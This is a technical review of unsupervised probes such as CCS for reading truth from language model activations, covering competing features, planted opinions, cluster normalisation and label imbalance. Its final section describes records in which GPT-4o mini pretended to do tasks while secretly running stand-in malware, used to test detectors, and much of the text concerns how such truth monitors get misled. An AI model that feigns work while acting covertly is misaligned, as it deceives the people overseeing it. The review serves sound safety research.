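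The theorem covers loss, not accuracy, so a classifier can sometimes still beat 50%. Suppose nine true texts lie at 1 and one at −9, while nine false texts lie at −1 and one at 9. Both averages are 0, yet a cut-off at 0 classifies 18 of the 20 texts correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) recommends this kind of single deletion for removing gender from word vectors, but warns that outliers can affect it. Roger's result shows that outliers didn't keep the probes accurate on his data.

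The same result would occur with several truth-like features, so it is not strong evidence for Burns's reading that there is really only one. Suppose one direction tracks the truth and another tracks what most people believe, and the two agree on most but not all questions. The class averages differ along both directions, and a single deletion makes them equal along both. A participant in the discussion of Roger's results showed this with artificial data containing two separate features that each predicted the label. After the deletion, no linear classifier worked well.

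Burns suggested a way to look for the same direction without labels, which is to divide the texts by a CCS probe's answers and take the difference between the averages of the two groups. If the classes are the same size and the probe is right with probability a, with mistakes unrelated to anything else in the activations, then this difference is

(2a − 1)δ

Let δ be the difference between the average activations of true and false texts. If the two groups are equal in size and a probe with 90% accuracy makes its mistakes at random, the difference between the averages of the texts it labels true and false is 0.8δ, which is shorter but points the same way. More unlabelled texts would then make the estimate of that direction more precise. Real mistakes are less random, because a text is more likely to be misclassified when something unrelated to truth shifts its activation along the probe's direction.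 And if the probe has learned Alice's opinion instead of truth, the averages will give a more precise direction for Alice's opinion.

### How much the contrast pairs contribute

If many directions work about equally well, the method of choosing among them may not matter much. Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that contrast pairs account for nearly all of CCS's accuracy. Once a researcher has the pairs and subtracts the averages, standard methods find a useful direction without any loss based on logical consistency. He compared this with earlier work on word vectors, in which the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he" varied mainly along one direction, but noted that this result came from only ten pairs.

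Emmons's evidence is a comparison that Burns and colleagues had already made. He cites average accuracies of 71.2% for CCS, 69.2% for the principal component method and 69.8% for bimodal salience search, so the two simpler methods reach 97% and 98% of CCS's score. The paper's preprint instead gives 70.1% and 70.2% for the simpler methods, which makes both ratios about 98.5% and slightly strengthens his argument.

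These ratios overstate how close the simpler methods come to CCS, because guessing already scores 50%. If we count only accuracy above 50%, the simpler methods achieve 91% and 93% of CCS's gain with Emmons's figures, or about 95% with the preprint's. Random probes would be an even fairer baseline, but Burns and colleagues didn't test any.

The averages also hide differences between models. The principal component method beat CCS by 3.6 points on RoBERTa but trailed it by 3.3 on UnifiedQA. On T0, which is excluded from the averages, it trailed CCS by 12.3 points and bimodal salience search by 13.7. The choice of method can therefore matter a lot when truth isn't the direction of greatest variance.

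The constant b, which CCS has and the simpler methods lack, has no effect on a trained probe's answers. Emmons suspected that b might explain the remaining gap, but it could do so only by affecting which direction training finds.

Farquhar and colleagues checked whether CCS and principal components also give the same answers. Two methods with accuracies a and b whose mistakes are independent would agree on a share

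ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the questions. For accuracies of 90% and 80%, that is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. In every combination of model and dataset they tested, the actual agreement was higher than this formula predicts. They take this as support for Emmons, and as a reason to expect that results about these methods will carry over to future ones with different motivations.

But some questions are harder than others, so almost any two methods will share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. Agreement above that level shows that CCS and principal components behave similarly, but it doesn't show that they use the same feature. The results for Chinchilla are more direct evidence for Emmons's claim. Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods at several of its layers and found that principal components and k-means, a standard clustering method, were generally at least as accurate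 as CCS. At the layer used in their main experiments, both also varied less between random starts than CCS did.

This means the design of the pairs deserves more effort than the loss does. It also makes any unintended difference within the pairs more dangerous, because every method that relies on them can pick it up.

### When random starts disagree

If a dataset has one clear direction, the starting weights shouldn't matter much. Roger trained CCS ten times on single datasets where its accuracy was high and found that the directions were broadly similar. He considered a cosine similarity of 0.4 large for models of these widths. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03.

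Schouten and Bloem included datasets on which CCS does less well. The table gives the average accuracy over their 30 random starts on Llama-2-7b and the standard deviation between starts, in percentage points. They read activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. In RTE, as in SNLI, the task is to judge whether one text follows from another.

| Dataset | At the answer | At the full stop |
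|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

Every start leads to almost the same result on cities, but on RTE most starts lead to a probe little better than guessing. SNLI is the most troublesome case for a user because the method can work, but not reliably. Elsewhere, Schouten and Bloem report a median of 86% for SNLI at the answer token and a worst run of 49%, which suggests that a typical run does well while others fail completely. Reading the activations one token later raised the average by 14 points without more data.

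A user could train many probes and keep the one with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, but this works only if the accurate runs also have the lowest loss. Schouten and Bloem report the accuracy of all their runs, but not whether choosing by loss would have selected the accurate ones. Someone without labels can still see that probes from different runs disagree, so some of them must be wrong.

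### Reading the eigenvalues

Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method gives a possible reason for the instability. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the two texts in a pair fall on opposite sides of zero along one direction. The first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest if the texts differ in only one feature, but several eigenvalues will be large if the texts differ in several features.

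For instance, suppose that one text in each pair lies at 2 and the other at −2 along the truth direction, and that they differ in no other way. The average of −2st is 8 along that direction and 0 along every perpendicular one. Then add a second, unrelated feature that puts the texts at 2.2 and −2.2 in random order. The two largest eigenvalues, averaged over pairs, are now 9.68 and 8. A direction halfway between the features scores 8.84, only 9% below the best. Because truth, the other feature and a mixture of the two have similar scores, a small change in the data or the starting weights can change which one a probe learns.

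This matches what Schouten and Bloem found. On Amazon reviews, where CCS is accurate and stable, the first eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest. On COPA, the first two stand out, and on SNLI the values decline more gradually. Across their nine datasets, CCS was less reliable on those with flatter spectra. These results come from one layer of one model, so the pattern is promising but not yet established.

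A dataset can also be designed to produce several large eigenvalues. In another experiment, Schouten and Bloem took statements about cities and varied the country and the presence of "not", giving four versions of each statement. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they would be true without the "not", and the third by whether they contained "not". The researchers could name all three directions because they had built the dataset to include every combination. With an ordinary dataset, a user who sees several large eigenvalues does not know what they represent.

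More data helps rule out large eigenvalues that come only from noise. If the spectrum is still flat with many pairs, then the pairs differ in more than one feature.

### When the strongest direction is sentiment

COPA was not designed to mislead probes, but it shows what such a competing feature can look like. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects. One question describes a host serving dinner to his guests and asks whether the guests were gracious or went hungry. One member of the contrast pair ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2".

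The top direction from the eigenvalue method got only 53% of these questions right. To find out what it tracked instead, Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values. Unpleasant choices were consistently at the high end and pleasant ones at the low end. In the dinner question, the text that chose hungry guests scored 3.2 and the one that chose gracious guests scored −2.3. In a question about a man pushing into a queue, confronting him scored 2.3 and smiling at him scored −2.9. Values were close to zero when neither choice was particularly pleasant or unpleasant, as in a question about whether pressing the gas pedal makes a car accelerate or opens its door.

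A probe that picks the unpleasant choice gets the dinner question wrong, but it correctly answers that a woman filed a restraining order against a man because he stalked her rather than because he called her. Over the whole dataset, such a probe is right about as often as it is wrong. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best CCS run. COPA has only 500 questions, so the two-point difference could easily be chance, but both results show that the activations contain information about the answer that most CCS runs miss.

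The principal component method has the same problem, scoring 54% with its first component and 71% with its second. Always taking the second component wouldn't solve it, because the second is also the best on RTE, at 68%, but the first is the best on film reviews. For number comparisons read at the full stop, the fourth component scores 94%, while the first three score between 52% and 56%. Schouten and Bloem needed labels to find out which component was most accurate.

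A user without labels can still see that COPA pairs differ in at least two ways, read the extreme examples and recognise sentiment. This is worth doing because it takes only a few minutes and might reveal that a probe has learned the wrong feature. But it works only for features that a person can recognise from examples, and the user may settle on an explanation too quickly. Schouten and Bloem didn't measure how accurately the direction predicts sentiment across all the questions.

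A single large eigenvalue can come from two features that always agree in the data. In the example with strengths of 2 and 2.2, suppose that the second feature is Alice's opinion and that Alice is right about every question. The two features then agree on every question, and the spectrum has one eigenvalue of 17.68 and no other large one. The corresponding direction is a mixture of truth and Alice's opinion, and nothing in the spectrum indicates how a probe along it will behave on questions she gets wrong. Adding questions that she gets right half the time would make the data more informative, even though it would flatten the spectrum.

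*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same difficulty for probes trained on data in which the truth and a prescribed answer always determine each other. Someone who knows which feature a probe might be tracking instead of truth can write test questions on which the two disagree.

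## Experiments that plant a competing feature

Researchers seldom know which features compete with truth in an ordinary dataset, but they can add one themselves. They change only the prompt, so that a known property unrelated to the correct answers splits the examples in half, and then check whether the trained probe predicts that property or the correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues did this in 2023 with Chinchilla, the original T5 and the version of T5 trained to follow instructions. In each setting, they trained CCS from 50 random starts and compared it with the principal component method, k-means, random probes and a supervised ceiling. The ceiling is slightly too high because they measured it on the same examples they used for training.

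Each probe gets one score for how often it matches the truth and another for how often it matches the planted property. The truth and the planted property give the same answer on half of the examples and opposite answers on the other half. A probe can match both when they agree but always matches exactly one when they differ, so the two scores add up to at most 150%. A probe that matches the planted property every time is therefore right about the truth exactly half the time.

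### Two random words

The ordinary prompt shows a film review, asks whether its sentiment is positive or negative, and ends with one of the two answers. Farquhar and colleagues added a word after the answer, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word.

On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompt. With the extra word, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. The principal component method and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, split into two groups, and in many of them the probe matched the added word on every review. Sentiment still formed a visible but less prominent grouping in the activations.

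A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same answer and so fail the consistency requirement. A probe that sorts the reviews by word with a low loss must track an "exclusive or", like the letter-counting probe, giving a high probability to "positive" before "Banana" and to "negative" before "Shed".

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a combination can survive subtracting the averages. Suppose the answer shifts the activations more when "Banana" follows it than when "Shed" does. The table gives made-up positions along one direction.

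| End of the text | Original position | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 3 | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −3 | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | 1 | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | 1 |

The "positive" texts average 2 and the "negative" texts average −2. Subtracting these averages removes the typical effect of the answer, but that effect is larger than average in the "Banana" texts and smaller in the "Shed" texts. The positive and negative texts therefore end up at 1 and −1 in the "Banana" pairs, and at −1 and 1 in the "Shed" pairs. The two texts in each pair are on opposite sides of zero, as the CCS loss requires, and the added word alone determines which text is on which side. The differences within pairs are 2 and −2, so their variance is 4. If truth produced differences of 1 and −1 along another direction, their variance would be 1, and the principal component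 method would select the added word instead of truth. More reviews would make the estimated averages more precise but wouldn't change these positions.

The unsupervised probes did not always learn the planted word. On DBpedia, the correct choice of topic was the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations, and the planted word was the second most prominent. The principal component method and k-means did well on the topics, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the planted word. Results for the original T5 were similar to Chinchilla's on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but accuracy was lower. On DBpedia, every unsupervised method was near chance on T5, even though the supervised probe solved the task. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected by the planted word, but some of its CCS probes still learned it.

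### A stated opinion

Real text often contains opinions, so they are a more realistic feature to plant than the word "Banana". In the experiment with Alice's randomly chosen opinions, the prompt introduces her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gives the review, her opinion and a request for the model's own view, and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

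On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups, which suggests that her opinion was a stronger competing feature than the added words. Farquhar and colleagues found the problem at every layer they tried.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the strength of the competing feature by having Alice repeat her opinion up to seven times. One statement was enough to mislead the probes on Chinchilla and the original T5, but it took several on the instruction-trained T5. The two versions of T5 have the same number of parameters, so size doesn't explain why they differ. The researchers suspect that instruction training made the model more robust.

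These probes may not represent Alice's opinion at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe would give the same answers if it only detected whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text were the same word. The words match only in the text that ends with Alice's opinion of the review, so a probe that detects matches always gives her answer.

The two explanations are equally bad for a user who wants the sentiment of the review, because either way the probe is wrong whenever Alice is. They have different implications for future models, because word matching is a shallow feature that a better prompt could avoid, while a representation of another person's beliefs would be much harder to remove.

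### An implied opinion

Another experiment, on the DBpedia task, makes simple word matching less likely. Each prompt starts with three examples of Alice's answers, which are all correct in the ordinary version. In the modified version, Alice is an anti-capitalist and avoids the answer "Company" even when it is right. Half of the test entries are about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the non-company entries, so that reversing a probe couldn't hide wrong answers about companies.

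On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answer on companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. The principal component method and k-means stayed accurate on companies. However, the activations formed four clusters, divided by correct choice and by whether the entry was about a company, so Farquhar and colleagues think these methods were also at risk.

Alice's opinion is only partly implicit. According to the prompt, she always gives the wrong answer about companies and will do so again in the next example. The prompt doesn't include her answer to the final question, but a probe could reproduce that answer without representing her beliefs. If the probe combined truth with a stronger feature that marks the option "Company" as unlikely, it would be wrong about companies and right about most other topics.

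The effect also appeared in only one of the three models. On the original T5, CCS was about 60% accurate on other topics under both prompts and much more accurate on companies. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the probe mostly detects whether an entry is about a company. On the instruction-trained T5, accuracy was high on all topics under both prompts.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on Mistral-7B, a model from 2023. With the modified prompt, most of their CCS probes were accurate on companies, a few were near chance, and none consistently gave Alice's answer. The principal component method got every company question right. The team had the same difficulty on two other models. They think the most likely reason is size, since Mistral-7B has a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla. In their view, the smaller model represents Alice's opinion less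 clearly than the correct choice.

But the smaller models did respond to Alice's opinion. When Laurito and colleagues asked the models directly, Mistral-7B's accuracy on companies fell from 96% with the ordinary prompt to 39% with the modified one, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 97% to 17%. These models must have represented something about Alice's rule to follow it, although perhaps not prominently at the layer where the probes read the activations. Training probes on several sizes of the same model would show whether size is the reason. The result on Mistral-7B also favours unsupervised probes, because they remained accurate with the prompt that made the model's own answers inaccurate.

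### Changing the wording

A prompt can also change which feature a probe finds when nobody has planted one. Farquhar and colleagues tested two prompts with instructions to take TruthfulQA questions literally. The "professor" version addresses the instructions to a Professor Smith, and the "literal" version leaves the professor out. On Chinchilla, both made the probes more accurate than the default prompt did, especially for the principal component method and k-means, so the improvement didn't depend on naming a character. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the other two models, and most results on the original T5 were close to chance.

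Laurito and colleagues found too much variation between runs to draw conclusions from TruthfulQA, which they also consider full of ambiguous questions. They repeated the test on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on Mistral-7B.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
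| Principal component method | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised score didn't change, so a linear probe trained with labels could extract the answers equally well from all three versions. The additional instructions seem to have made the difference between true and false more prominent, which helped only the methods that rely on prominence. With the "professor" prompt, the principal component method came within two points of the ceiling without using labels for training. Mistral-7B's direct answers, however, were less accurate with the professor prompt (65%) than with the default prompt (72%).

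Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions wouldn't affect a probe that detected knowledge. The instructions could instead be clarifying the task, since a question about breaking a mirror can be about folklore or physical events. Even so, the default wording gave the least accurate unsupervised probes on both Chinchilla and Mistral-7B.

Earlier in 2023, Roger had found a related sensitivity by adding the same text after the answer in every example. On UnifiedQA, this made no difference. On GPT-J, adding a full stop was harmless, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate at the last layer. Supervised probes on the same activations did not lose accuracy. Because the added text never varied, it could not split the examples into two groups as "Banana" and "Shed" did. It seems to have made truth less prominent in the activations without removing it.

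CCS did better with these endings when Roger read the activations eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of a model like GPT-J mainly contains what the model needs to predict the next token. That information may include whether the answer is right when the text ends in "Yes" or "No", but not when it ends in an unrelated phrase. This doesn't explain why supervised probes still worked at the last layer, which Roger also found puzzling.

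### A low loss without truth

Contrast pairs can contain a strong competing feature even when nothing is added to the prompt. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) paired simple sentences with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained CCS probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model Meta released in 2023. The last two columns of the table give the average probability of being true that the probes assigned to each kind of sentence.

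| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Plain sentences | Negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 57% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.04 |

All three losses are far below the 0.20 that a probe would get by always giving the same answer, yet the accuracy is barely above chance. At layers 56 and 60, the probes learned to call plain sentences true and negated ones false. At layer 52, they learned something else unrelated to truth. Roger's probes had the opposite mismatch, since they were accurate despite a high loss.

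Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages and divided by the standard deviations, which should have hidden the negation. This may have failed partly because the results in the table come from small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units instead of linear probes. Suppose plain sentences lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In each coordinate, both groups have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No linear probe can separate them, but a network with a hidden layer can check whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

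Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from the other methods and settings they tried, so the hidden layer may not fully explain the failure. The choice of late layers may also have contributed. CCS can work on negated sentences, since Marks and Tegmark trained accurate linear CCS probes on statements about cities and their negations. The low loss would not have revealed a failure in either case.

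Labels did not solve the negation problem in these tests. Supervised probes trained on plain sentences about other subjects were 81% to 83% accurate on plain scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, even though the training data now included the plain version of each fact.

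They also argue that stricter consistency requirements wouldn't single out truth. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. Requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some such alternatives but leave many others.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues responded to the planted-feature experiments with a method called cluster normalisation. It changes how researchers prepare the activations and leaves the probes themselves alone:

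1. For each contrast pair, average the vectors of the two texts. One text is true and the other false, so the effect of truth should roughly cancel out, while anything the two texts share, such as "Banana", remains.
2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and require at least five pairs in each cluster.
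3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" texts from the "positive" texts and the mean of the "negative" texts from the "negative" texts, then divide by the standard deviations.
4. Train CCS or the principal component method on the result.

In the earlier example, clustering would separate the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs. The "positive" texts have a mean of 3 in one cluster and 1 in the other, and subtracting the mean within each cluster moves them all to 0. The same happens to the "negative" texts, so there is nothing left for a probe to find along this direction.

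When testing, Laurito and colleagues subtract averages over the whole test set, because new examples may not belong to any of the old clusters. The probe must therefore work on activations that still contain the competing feature.

The table gives average accuracies (%) on film reviews at layer 24 of Mistral-7B.

| Planted feature | Method | Ordinary averages | Cluster averages | Supervised ceiling |
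|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Principal component method | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component method | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation closed more than half of the gap to the ceiling in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the principal component method with Alice's opinion, it gained one point. A method that had selected her opinion would score about 50% on sentiment. This one scored 68% before normalisation, which suggests that her opinion was not the direction of greatest variance and that normalisation had less to remove.

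The original CCS score was 56%, and most CCS probes were near chance on sentiment with the modified prompt. But Laurito and colleagues report that only a few of the probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion. The rest seem to have failed in some other way, so the gain of 21 points may not come entirely from removing her opinion. On several other models, her opinion did often mislead the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

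Laurito and colleagues tested six models of up to about 8 billion parameters, all released by 2024, at four depths. With random words, clustering usually helped. With Alice's opinion, the gains were smaller, and clustering made the probes worse on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. In the test of wording on CommonClaim, clustering changed no accuracy in the table above by more than one point. With the implied opinion, the ordinary probes were already correct, so there was nothing for clustering to fix.

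The method depends on truth cancelling out when the two vectors are averaged. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It could fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the whole review, and the review's tone doesn't depend on which answer follows. If the clusters divided the reviews by sentiment, the "positive" answer would be true throughout one cluster and false throughout the other. Subtracting each cluster's averages would then remove the truth signal completely.

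These experiments planted random opinions that were right half the time, so they avoided a milder version of this problem and did not test it. If Alice were right about 90% of the reviews, clustering by her opinion would produce groups in which 90% of the reviews had the same correct answer. Truth would keep only 36% of its variance within each group, so removing the competing feature would also make truth harder to find.

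### How many beliefs does a model represent?

Cluster normalisation addresses features such as random words, but Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge the model attributes to a character. Whether this matters depends on how many such sets of beliefs a model represents.

Burns expected a model to have few truth-like features, because it would often benefit from representing whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it, but seldom whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt was about him. Burns thought one to three bits would usually be enough to choose among these features. In 2022, Burns suggested that these bits could be obtained without labels, because if a model knows more than people do, on some questions the feature for human opinion gives about 50% while the feature for the model's own belief gives a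 confident answer.

In a post published with their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that this test could fail because the characters a model represents don't have to be human. An advanced system might represent another system that is just as knowledgeable, or one that agrees with it about everything except the question at issue. A capable system might do this often, because imagining that it is wrong about something is a useful way to reason. Both features would then yield confident answers to the hard questions. Some features might also appear only with particular prompts, in which case no single search would find them all.

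They tried to show this directly, using statements that implied a political position associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped CCS would find those beliefs, but it produced inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Possible reasons include a wrong hypothesis, a model too weak to notice the pattern, an error in the code and a failure to generalise from the training statements to the test statements. Most of the authors still gave the hypothesis a probability of 90% to 95%, and one gave it 75%. They put the chance that CCS won't directly help with aligning AI systems above 95%, and the chance that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general won't directly help at about 70%.

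The experiments show clearly that CCS and similar methods can follow a prominent feature instead of the truth, but there is much less evidence that the features they followed were other people's beliefs. In the experiment with a stated opinion, the methods may have been matching words. The implied opinion affected one method on one model, and the political experiment failed. Burns's expectation of a short list was also a prediction about future models and had not been tested directly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might store its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of its characters. They say evidence of such a difference would change their minds, but they had looked for a way to exploit it and had not found one.

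### From planted features to natural data

The random words compete unusually strongly with truth because "Banana" or "Shed" is the last word of the text, where the probe reads the activations, and divides the reviews exactly in half. The experiments show what happens when something other than truth is most prominent, but not how often that happens in ordinary data. Probes were accurate on the same film reviews with ordinary prompts, so it doesn't always happen. Schouten and Bloem found that the strongest direction in COPA tracked whether an answer was pleasant, so it can happen without a planted feature. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a pattern as simple as some questions beginning with "What" and others with "Why" could mislead a probe unnoticed. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested techniques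 with more realistic difficulties, and none was reliable on all of them.

Planted features can also be used to check a particular probe. A user can plant a feature, gradually strengthen it, and see when the probe switches to it, as Farquhar and colleagues did by repeating Alice's opinion. If the probe switches at the first mention, the feature it was tracking was not much more prominent than the planted one. The check needs no labels, but it measures only how prominent the original feature is, so a probe that had learned what most people believe could pass easily.

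None of these studies varied the number of contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues changed the prompt, the model and the random starting weights, while Laurito and colleagues always trained on 70% of each dataset. The theory predicts that with more pairs containing random words, the principal component method would more consistently pick out the random words on film reviews and the topic on DBpedia. It makes no such clear prediction for CCS, because probes trained on identical data found different features when their starting weights differed.

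Additional pairs could help most directly with cluster normalisation, because small clusters have unbalanced answers by chance. If each pair in a cluster of m is equally likely to have either answer, the truth feature keeps on average 1 − 1/m of its variance, or 80% in a cluster of five and 99% in a cluster of 100. More data would reduce this loss only if it made the clusters larger, not if it just added clusters of the same size.

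## Tests on less favourable data

In most benchmarks for unsupervised probes, the answers are balanced, every question has a correct answer, and truth tends to stand out in the activations. A large dataset collected from actual use may have none of these advantages. Most computer commands are harmless, many questions have no settled answer, and real text is full of opinions that a language model may represent more prominently than truth.

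Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, released in 2024, in the versions trained only to predict text. Each method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one, but no information about how the answers were balanced or which competing features the data contained.

The simplest method was to ask the model directly. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labelled some examples, then labelled more with those labels in its prompt, and repeated this several times. The unsupervised probes were CCS and the principal component method. An "easy-to-hard" probe was trained on labelled comparisons of two numbers, in the hope that the same direction would work on the hard task. Random probes were the baseline, and probes and prompts given correct labels for the hard task were the ceilings.

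### Features that stand out more than truth

Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution to a school maths problem from GSM8K, and a statement that the first solution was better. Canavan and colleagues then marked one solution, chosen at random, by adding a sentence in which a professor agrees with it, filling it with extra punctuation, or rewriting it in the past or future tense.

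The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation, and within 2 points with a changed tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the opinion lowered accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three changes. Cluster normalisation had often helped with planted words, but it made no appreciable difference here.

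Some of the lost accuracy could come from a change in the model's own estimate of the answer, rather than from salience. Unlike punctuation, a professor's answer is evidence about a maths problem. The professor was right only half the time, but a model that reads one prompt at a time can't detect this. Even a perfect truth probe would reflect the changed estimate. Measuring how much variance each feature accounts for would help to separate the two explanations.

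The other two datasets contain naturally occurring competing features. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly tracked political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better than factual accuracy.

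Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites, labelled for properties such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. Even with a prompt about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly follow whichever feature is more salient, regardless of the prompt. But they infer which feature is more salient from the same results. An 8-billion-parameter model may also lack the knowledge to check many of LIAR's political claims, although it can easily recognise their political leaning. That would make the truth feature weak, and no probe could recover the missing knowledge. Either way, the user gets a probe that sorts statements by party.

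### When most answers are the same

Tom Angsten and Ami Hays first measured how label imbalance affects CCS in their 2023 report *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, after noticing the problem while trying to replicate the original CCS results. Using some of the original models and datasets, they removed examples with one of the two answers until the rest had the imbalance they wanted. On film reviews, performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, this happened only at 10/90, and the decline was milder.

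Both accuracy and AUROC fell on the film reviews, so training must have found a worse direction, not just a misplaced cut-off. Removing examples also shrinks the dataset, which might contribute to the drop. But cutting a balanced set to a 10/90 split removes only about 44% of it, and CCS usually needs few examples.

Canavan and colleagues varied the balance of GSM8K training sets from only incorrect solutions to only correct ones. This time each prompt showed a single solution, which the probe had to judge. According to the simple theory, the two extremes should be equally bad, because in both cases subtracting the averages removes the truth signal completely. As expected, CCS and the principal component method did much worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data. But the researchers were surprised that both methods did at least as well with only incorrect solutions as with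 balanced data.

One possible reason, which they did not test, is that incorrect solutions vary more along the truth direction than correct ones do. Under the simple theory, all true texts lie at one point along this direction and all false texts at another. But a small model might classify nearly every correct solution as correct and miss the mistake in many incorrect ones. A set of only incorrect solutions would then contain many that the model represents as correct and many that it represents as incorrect, and subtracting an average would not remove that variation.

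Suppose, for illustration, that the model's internal estimate of correctness averages 2 for correct solutions, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and −1 for incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Training set | Variance of the estimate | Share of the balanced variance |
|---|---|---|
| Half correct, half incorrect | 3.5 | 100% |
| Only incorrect | 2.25 | 64% |
| Only correct | 0.25 | 7% |

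A probe trained on the incorrect solutions could find the direction for "seems right", which would also rank correct solutions above incorrect ones in the test set. If this explanation is right, what matters is how balanced the model's own judgements are, and a collection with lopsided labels may be less lopsided in the activations. A supervised probe could test this explanation by measuring whether incorrect solutions are more spread out. The explanation also implies that the method should fail on a one-sided collection in which every case looks equally clear to the model.

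### Safe and malicious commands

Computer commands are a more realistic test of imbalance. Canavan and colleagues took records from an earlier study in which GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, worked on tasks by typing commands. The model tried to do the task in the safe records, but in the malicious ones it only pretended to while downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. Filtering left 3,438 sequences of ten commands, covering 157 tasks. No task appeared in both the training and test sets.

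In the training sets, 50%, 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. At 99% and 100%, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which scored 0.87 on the 70B model. That probe isn't trained on the commands, so their balance can't affect it. On the 8B model it scored 0.67, less than the 0.75 CCS scored on the same model with balanced data.

The unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced commands. In a forum post, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that tracked length would have accuracy close to chance.

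An accident in how the data came about could push scores the other way. In 58% of the safe sequences, a weaker model wrote at least one of the commands, and this never happened in the malicious ones. A detector for the weaker model's style would rank those 58% above every malicious sequence and be unable to order the rest, for an AUROC of

0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79

Nearly every method scored lower than that on the imbalanced data, so most were not making full use of the clue. But the clue could have raised any of the scores somewhat.

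More data of the same kind would help a supervised probe, because it would contain more malicious sequences. It would not restore the truth signal that an unsupervised probe loses when the averages are subtracted, because that loss depends only on the class balance.

Canavan and colleagues suggest asking the language model for rough labels and using them to rebalance the training set. How well this works depends on how accurate the labels are. Suppose, for illustration, that they flag 80% of malicious sequences and 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 sequences, 100 of them malicious, they would flag 80 malicious and 990 safe ones. In a training set that is half flagged and half unflagged, about 96% of the sequences would still be safe.

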